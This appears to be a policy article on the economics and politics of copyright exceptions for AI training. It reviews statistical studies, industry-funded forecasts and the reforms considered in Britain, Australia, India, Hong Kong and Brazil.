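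Christian Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, notes in *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025), a study for the European Parliament, that a few rights holders, such as stock photography websites, account for most use of existing opt-out tools. Developers can therefore lose access to large collections while most individual creators remain unprotected.

### What the statistical studies compare

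*Copyright and the Dynamics of Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (Peukert, 2025) provides the most direct statistics on AI. It compares countries worldwide on AI research papers, participation in open-source AI projects, AI patent filings and new AI companies. Peukert explains in an article for CEPA that he sorted countries into three groups by the breadth of their copyright exceptions and used regressions to account for income, population and research spending. Permissive countries produced 38% more AI patents and 32% more AI ventures a month than restrictive ones.

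The restrictive group includes most of South America, while the permissive group includes the United States, Japan and, surprisingly, the UK, where the law permits mining only for non-commercial research, as Rosati points out. A scale designed for academic research might still rate Britain highly, and Infojustice has published a map of that kind. But because the study classes Britain as permissive, British AI companies count as evidence for a kind of law Britain doesn't have, so the study is of little use to a British government deciding whether to allow commercial training.

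The article gives no result that excludes the United States, whose AI industry is so large that it could account for much of the difference. It also doesn't compare the same countries before and after a change in the law. Countries with strong technology industries may pass looser laws because those industries ask for them. In his later study for the Parliament, Peukert calls the result a correlation and says the effect of copyright is difficult to separate from other differences between countries. He puts the advantage in that study at about 0.5% faster growth in research output, patents and new companies.

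Palmedo (2017), in *R&D Spending and Patenting in the Technology Hardware Sector*, studied an older industry with a better design. He followed makers of computers, phones, semiconductors and similar products from 2000 to 2014, with at least 960 observations of company research spending each year. Seven countries had fair use by 2014. He recorded when each country's law changed, so Singapore counts as having fair use only from 2006, and he controlled for lasting differences between countries and for changes over time that affected all of them. Fair use was associated with 5.25% higher research spending.

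Excluding American companies, which supplied about 26% of the observations, raised the figure to 6.16%, so the result doesn't depend on them. But it relies on the few countries that adopted fair use during those years, such as Singapore, Israel and South Korea, and anything else that raised research spending there at the same time could distort it. Palmedo also assigned each company's spending to its home country, wherever the research took place. A second test, on patents, found an effect in the same direction, but it was statistically weak.

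It is unclear how far findings about hardware apply to AI. Fair use may help a company that makes video recorders because its customers want to copy television programmes, which must be legal where they live. An AI developer, however, can train a model in one country and sell it in another.

The evidence is stronger for academic research. *Copyright's impact on data mining in academic research* found that data mining made up a significantly smaller share of research where scholars needed the rights holder's specific consent. The share was even smaller where the rule of law was stronger, which is consistent with researchers obeying the restriction. Universities can't easily move a project to another country, so a copyright exception could matter more to them than to a large AI company.

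### Forecasts that technology companies paid for

*Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence Policy Recommendations for Global AI Leadership* (2026), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, compares countries by their laws. CCIA cites Japan, Singapore, Israel and the EU as favourable examples, and says the UK, Australia and India are considering approaches that "may inhibit AI development". The EU's place among the favourable examples is odd, because OpenAI told the White House that European opt-outs were holding developers back.

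CCIA, an industry association, commissioned the consultancy Europe Economics through its research arm to study investment. The study used a poll of 500 developers, investors and others in the British AI industry to build scenarios for annual investment with and without a copyright exception for commercial AI training, according to CCIA's *New Research Shows the Importance of Copyright and AI Regulation* (2025). Many respondents would benefit from an exception, and they were predicting their response to a law that didn't exist.

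*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a Meta-funded paper for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, estimates that a copyright exception with no opt-out could add €1.2 trillion to the EU's GDP by 2035. Keeping the opt-out would preserve €942 billion of that, compared with a rule requiring permission, which Biga expects to slow AI development substantially. He warns that strict rules will drive companies abroad, but recommends keeping the opt-out because developers have already invested on that basis.

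Implement Consulting Group's *The TDM Equation* (2026), which Google and CCIA's European branch commissioned, also estimates €1.2 trillion, but as the annual gain from widespread use of generative AI under Europe's current law. Biga's estimate reaches that figure only if the opt-out is removed. Much of the gain in such forecasts comes from businesses using AI, and European businesses can use models trained in the United States. Biga responds that countries with strict rules will lack models that understand their languages and culture. That concern is reasonable for smaller languages but much weaker for Britain, since American developers already train on vast amounts of English.

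### How a looser law could slow AI down

Free access to existing works may also discourage people from making new ones. *Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) examines this with a mathematical model of a regulator, an AI company and a group of creators over two periods. The regulator decides how much the company must pay for training on creators' work. Creators choose whether to make something without AI, make it with the company's AI or make nothing. Work they make without AI in the first period can improve the company's AI in the second.

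If plenty of older material is available, free use helps everyone, because developers can build better models and creators can earn more by using those models. Yang and Zhang think video generation is in this position. If developers have already used most of the older material, as with large language models, progress depends on new human work. Free use then weakens the incentive to produce that work and can slow AI development. A government that cares most about AI progress should then make developers pay more than a government that cares most about consumers should.

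The result also depends on how much copyright protection AI-made works get. When older material is scarce, free use still helps if that protection is weak, but does harm if it is strong, because strong protection draws more creators away from working by hand. In the model, only human work improves AI, although Yang and Zhang say their main findings hold as long as human work is more valuable for training than AI output. The model also has a single regulator, so it doesn't account for companies training under another country's law.

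Evidence from image websites suggests that people produce less when their work is made available for AI training. Peukert reports that uploads to the photo site Unsplash fell by roughly 20% after it released images for commercial AI use, and that the new pictures were less varied. Another study he cites found that output fell 21% on a platform that used contributors' work for training but stayed stable on a comparison platform.

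Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a different cause, competition from AI images. In December 2022, a large stock-image platform announced that it would admit AI-made pictures, except in categories involving brand names. Goldberg and Lam compared the two kinds of category before and after the change, and found that the number of new images made without AI fell by about 20% where AI was allowed. Total sales rose by 39% and the pictures became more varied, so buyers gained, but many human artists left. A change in copyright law might not have prevented this, because the platform could have admitted images from a model trained entirely on licensed work. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found a similar decline among illustrators on the Japanese art site Pixiv after an image generator launched. Comic artists, who need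 characters to look the same from panel to panel, were less affected.

These studies all concern pictures, and none measures whether the lost work made later AI models worse. But they help explain why Peukert does not recommend a free exception, even though his statistics favour permissive countries. In his economic model for the Parliament, a mandatory licence does best under most assumptions, because developers can use everything and creators have a reason to keep working. An exception with an opt-out, the EU's present rule, comes last, because it shrinks the supply of old works without paying for new ones. He expects consumers to bear most of the cost of the licence through higher prices. Most AI development happens outside Europe, so the licence would also need a way to collect payment for training that European copyright law does not cover.

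## What governments found when they considered a change

### Britain's opt-out proposal

British law allows text and data mining only for non-commercial research. In 2022 a Conservative government proposed extending the exception to any purpose, with no opt-out, but dropped the plan after creators and publishers objected. On 17 December 2024 its Labour successor opened a consultation on four options:

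- leave the law alone;
- require a licence for all training, including for models trained abroad and sold in Britain;
- create a broad exception with no opt-out;
- create an exception with an opt-out, and make developers disclose more about their training data.

The government preferred the exception with an opt-out. Its main argument was economic growth. It said doubt about the law was discouraging developers from investing and training AI models in Britain. A month later Matt Clifford, the technology investor who wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, recommended making the British rules at least as competitive as the EU's.

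Creators objected that they would have to act to keep a right they already had. On 25 February 2025, the day the consultation closed, newspapers across the country ran the same "Make It Fair" front page. More than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, released an album of recordings of empty studios.

The dispute then moved to Parliament, which was debating a data bill. Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, proposed amendments to make AI companies disclose which copyright works they had used, so that owners could enforce the existing law. The Lords repeatedly voted for versions of these amendments, and the government used its Commons majority to remove them. The Lords gave way in June 2025. The final compromise required ministers to publish a report on AI and copyright and an economic assessment of the four options by March 2026, according to Wiggin's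 *AI and copyright*.

### The responses and the retreat

The UK government's copyright consultation received 11,520 responses, 10,110 of them through an online survey. Among online respondents, 88% wanted licences in all cases and only 3% chose the government's plan, according to MLex's *UK AI copyright consultation shows vast majority want licenses in all cases* (2025). These figures don't measure public opinion, because most responses reflected the views of the creative industries and many used template answers from campaigning organisations. Technology companies favoured the two exceptions, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI*.

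Some of the AI developers and researchers the opt-out was supposed to help also criticized it. They told the government that it would still be stricter than the law in other countries, so it wouldn't make Britain competitive.

On 18 March 2026 the UK Government announced that it no longer preferred the exception with an opt-out, but it did not choose another option. It promised not to change the law until it was confident that a reform would serve both creators and the economy. It also admitted it didn't know how much AI investment a reform would secure.

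### The gains Britain could expect

The UK Government's economic assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out on the same day. The government was not aware of any frontier model training in British data centres. British companies and staff do help develop frontier models, and this work contributed about £2 billion to the economy in 2024. But much of this work can continue under current law, because designing a model doesn't necessarily involve copying books.

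British companies' share of the world's notable AI models fell from about 11% in 2010–14 to 3% in 2020–24 and 0% in 2025. The government thinks copyright is probably a barrier to training frontier models in Britain, but it also mentions the supply of computing power and the cost of energy. Copyright law can't easily explain the whole decline, because Parliament loosened it slightly in 2014 by adding the research exception. Copyright may have mattered more once developers needed billions of works to train a model.

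A survey cited in the assessment found that around a third of British AI start-ups were considering moving. Over 25% gave better funding or a larger market as the reason, and over 10% mentioned regulation, which covers much more than copyright.

Training data is also a small part of AI companies' spending. Sales of training data came to about £2.2 billion worldwide in 2024, or roughly 1% of the £197 billion invested in AI. But developers got much of their data without paying, so this figure doesn't show what licensing all of it would cost.

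The UK government expects the largest economic gains to come from businesses using AI. Wider use could add £55–140 billion to the economy in 2030, compared with £20–90 billion from the AI sector itself, based on an OECD estimate that the government calls highly uncertain. A copyright exception would add little to the gains from wider use, because British businesses can already use models trained abroad. Only about 1% of businesses said copyright-related legal risks were preventing or delaying their use of AI.

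An exception could do more for small companies that adapt existing models to specialist work. They are less able than OpenAI or Google to move their training abroad, and the government is still collecting evidence on how much copyright holds them back. But specialist data is less likely to be freely available online, so some of these companies would have to pay for access even with an exception.

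### What British creators could lose

The creative industries contributed £146 billion to the British economy in 2024. That includes £62 billion from software and computer services, a category that covers many AI companies. The other £84 billion is closer to what most people mean by the creative industries. Neither the £146 billion nor the £84 billion measures what a copyright exception would cost these industries.

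According to the assessment, there were about 14 major reported licensing deals in 2024 in which the content provider had a British parent company, and the buyers were four American AI companies. If a broad exception made such deals unnecessary, the lost income would mostly go to foreign firms. In the United States, by contrast, much of the money that American developers saved would stay in the country.

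Individual creators may not receive much of the current licensing income. Most deals involve large rights holders, and it is often unclear whether they pass any money on to freelancers. In one exception, a deal between the publisher HarperCollins and Microsoft reportedly paid authors $2,500 per book.

### Why the government chose no option

The British government did not put a monetary value on any of the options, because the evidence and the law in other countries were changing too quickly. The effects of a copyright exception for AI training depend heavily on the American courts. If developers can keep training on unlicensed works in the United States, a British exception would attract little new training, and creators would lose little income. If American courts require licences, an exception could make Britain a much more attractive place to train, but its creators would also lose much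 more income. Because the gain and the loss would grow together, even a final American ruling wouldn't show which was larger.

Requiring licences for every model sold in Britain could bring creators more money, but some developers might delay or withdraw their models, which could reduce the gains from wider use of AI. In 2024 Meta cancelled the European release of a Llama model, citing unpredictable regulation, but the government notes that the EU's transparency rules have not led companies to withdraw their models. Think tanks disagree about how licensing would affect the use of AI. The Centre for British Progress predicts that full licensing would greatly reduce it, while the Social Market Foundation expects it to keep growing whatever Britain does about copyright.

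### Getty's appeal

A court could restrict imported models before Parliament decides anything. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that a model should count as an infringing copy if making its weights in Britain would have been infringement, according to Adde (2026). The High Court accepted that a model could in principle be an infringing copy, but rejected Getty's claim because Stability AI's model contained none of Getty's pictures.

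In December 2025 the trial judge allowed Getty to appeal on this point (Popple and Acton, 2026), and the hearing was due in November 2026. If Getty wins, developers could face copyright claims in Britain over models they trained lawfully elsewhere. That would resemble the licensing rule for imported models that the government considered, and would carry the same risk that companies hold models back. The appeal won't settle how British law treats training in Britain, because Getty dropped that claim.

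Government policy is also unsettled. Osborne Clarke concluded from the March report that all the options were still open. The government has commissioned research on licensing and would have to publish a full impact assessment with any bill. Unless the law changes, commercial developers that copy protected works in Britain will usually need a licence.

### Australia's refusal

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, asked whether the country should adopt a text and data mining exception. Technology executives had argued that a change could attract billions of dollars in investment. On 26 October Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled the exception out, saying this gave creators certainty and that the government supported the creative industries. She also asked an expert group to consider a paid collective licensing system for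 AI, so other changes to the law were still possible.

The Australian government confirmed in April 2026 that it was not considering a copyright exception for AI training, according to the Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026). Stanciuc's *Australia AI copyright fight* (2026) reported that by July, AI companies including Anthropic were offering billions of dollars' worth of data centres in return for permission to train on Australian works, and that the governing Labor Party was split. That month, creators published an open letter with more than 7,000 signatures demanding that the government enforce the existing law, according to AdNews' *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech’s copyright violations* (2026).

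Prime Minister Anthony Albanese seemed to side with them. He said in July that no company should train AI on Australian work unless the artist controlled its use and price, and that "anything less" was theft. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creative industry groups, later quoted this when it accused his government of changing its position.

### "AI on Australian Terms"

On 15 September 2026 the independent senator David Pocock tabled confidential government proposals in the Senate under the title "AI on Australian Terms". They contained two options, according to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026). The first would let an AI company train on any unprotected Australian work once it had made deals with enough rights companies. Under the second, the company would make deals with industry bodies, which could also license works by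 non-members in the same industry.

Under both options, creators who didn't want their work used would have to "digitally protect" it. If a songwriter did nothing, AI companies could train on their songs without their agreement. Michaelia Cash, the opposition's legal affairs spokesperson, called the plan a text and data mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on". She wanted the government to enforce the current law and make AI companies negotiate with all rights holders. Unlike an ordinary exception with an opt-out, however, these proposals would make companies pay at least some owners before they could train.

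OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, reportedly said that the company wasn't ready to discuss training in Australia unless negotiations got past the "gating problem" of copyright. Dean Ormston, chief executive of APRA AMCOS, which licenses music for songwriters and publishers, replied that investment conditional on a country rewriting its property law "is not investment". He wanted training to happen in Australia under licence and offered to negotiate a price. In a submission to Parliament, APRA AMCOS wrote that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years.

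Anthropic signed its first Australian data centre deal. It will reportedly lease part of a proposed A$32 billion site in Queensland, although the local council had not yet approved the project. Unless copyright law changes, Anthropic is expected to use the site to run its Claude models, not to train them. In 2025, after the government refused a copyright exception for AI training, OpenAI also agreed to become a major customer of an Australian data centre.

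These deals show that Australia can attract data centres without changing its copyright law, but not that it can attract AI training, which OpenAI said depended on a change. The government would need to know how much extra investment training would bring, and whether that investment would be worth more than what creators gave up.

### Where the Australian plan stands

In November creators in other countries joined the opposition. The Digital Creators Coalition told Albanese that forced licensing would pay creators a tiny fraction of their work's value, end the market for voluntary licences and put Australia in breach of international treaties. According to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026), a former head of the competition regulator also urged the government to reconsider and warned of a constitutional challenge. He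 preferred negotiated licences or intervention by the courts.

On 24 November a parliamentary committee recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid by companies that train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for those that break the rules. *AI is learning from creators’ work* (Bansal, 2026) points out that the committee didn't explain how payment would work. *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (Cedar News, 2026) reports that the opposition supported looking for a new way to pay artists, but that the music industry still opposed any change to the law.

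The government is still consulting and expects to publish draft legislation in early 2027. The law firm Shine Lawyers is investigating a possible class action against several large AI developers. Bansal notes that a payment scheme and the lawsuit would conflict, because the scheme would let developers train on works for a fee, while the plaintiffs would argue that developers needed consent.

The committee's recommendation covers training in Australia. Companies that train on Australian songs in the United States would owe nothing under it, so creators would get new income only if developers moved some training to Australia. If few did, creators could lose some control over their work and receive little in return.

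### India, Hong Kong and Brazil

In December 2025 a committee set up by India's industry ministry proposed a mandatory licence that would let developers train AI on any work they could lawfully access, in return for royalties, with no right for creators to refuse. A central body would collect and distribute the royalties, and a government-appointed committee would set the rates, probably as a share of the developer's revenue. The ministry published the proposal for comment.

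Nasscom, which represents Indian technology companies, dissented and asked for a data mining exception with an opt-out. It argued that compulsory payments would slow innovation. Creators who oppose mandatory licences object that they would lose the right to refuse use of their work or negotiate their own price.

The Delhi High Court is considering the same issue under India's existing law. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI there in November 2024 for training ChatGPT on its articles without permission. The court asked whether storing the articles for training infringes copyright, whether an exception covers it, and whether an Indian court can hear the case when OpenAI's servers are in the United States. Two experts appointed to advise the court gave conflicting opinions.

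Hong Kong chose an approach close to the one Britain abandoned. In July 2024 its government proposed an exception that would cover commercial training unless owners opted out or already offered suitable licences. The government argued that places such as Japan, Singapore and the EU had exceptions and that Hong Kong needed one to compete as a technology centre. Copyright owners replied that licensing already worked. Technology companies generally supported an exception but worried that the conditions would limit its value. In February 2025 the government told legislators that it still intended to go ahead.

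Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Under the Senate's version, commercial developers would have to disclose which protected works they used and pay the owners, who could also prohibit the use. Universities, libraries and some other institutions could use works for research without paying. Technology companies said the disclosure and payment duties would discourage AI development in Brazil. Artists' groups supported the payment requirement and feared that the deputies would weaken it.

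### Refusal, opt-out or payment

| Design | Where governments have considered it | What developers get | What creators get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a commercial exception | Current law in Britain and Australia | No right to train without permission | Control over local training, but little power over training abroad |
| Exception with opt-out | Hong Kong; Britain's abandoned plan | Free use of works whose owners haven't objected | A chance to refuse or charge, if the opt-out works |
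| Payment with a right to refuse | Brazil; Australia's September options | Legal access to many works at a cost | Some income and some control |
| Mandatory licence | India | Access to all lawfully available works at a set price | Income, but no right to refuse |

An opt-out requires creators to find a reliable way to reserve their rights, and owners of the most valuable collections may be the first to withdraw them from training. A mandatory licence avoids that problem, but someone has to set a price and divide the money among millions of owners. Developers will train in other countries if the price is too high, while a very low price makes the licence close to a free exception.

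The Australian plans and Britain's proposed licensing rule also differ in when a company would have to pay. A large company can easily avoid a charge for training within a country by training abroad. A charge for selling a model in the country is harder to avoid, but it gives the company a reason not to sell it there. A small country has less power to impose a sales charge because the company loses less by staying out of its market.
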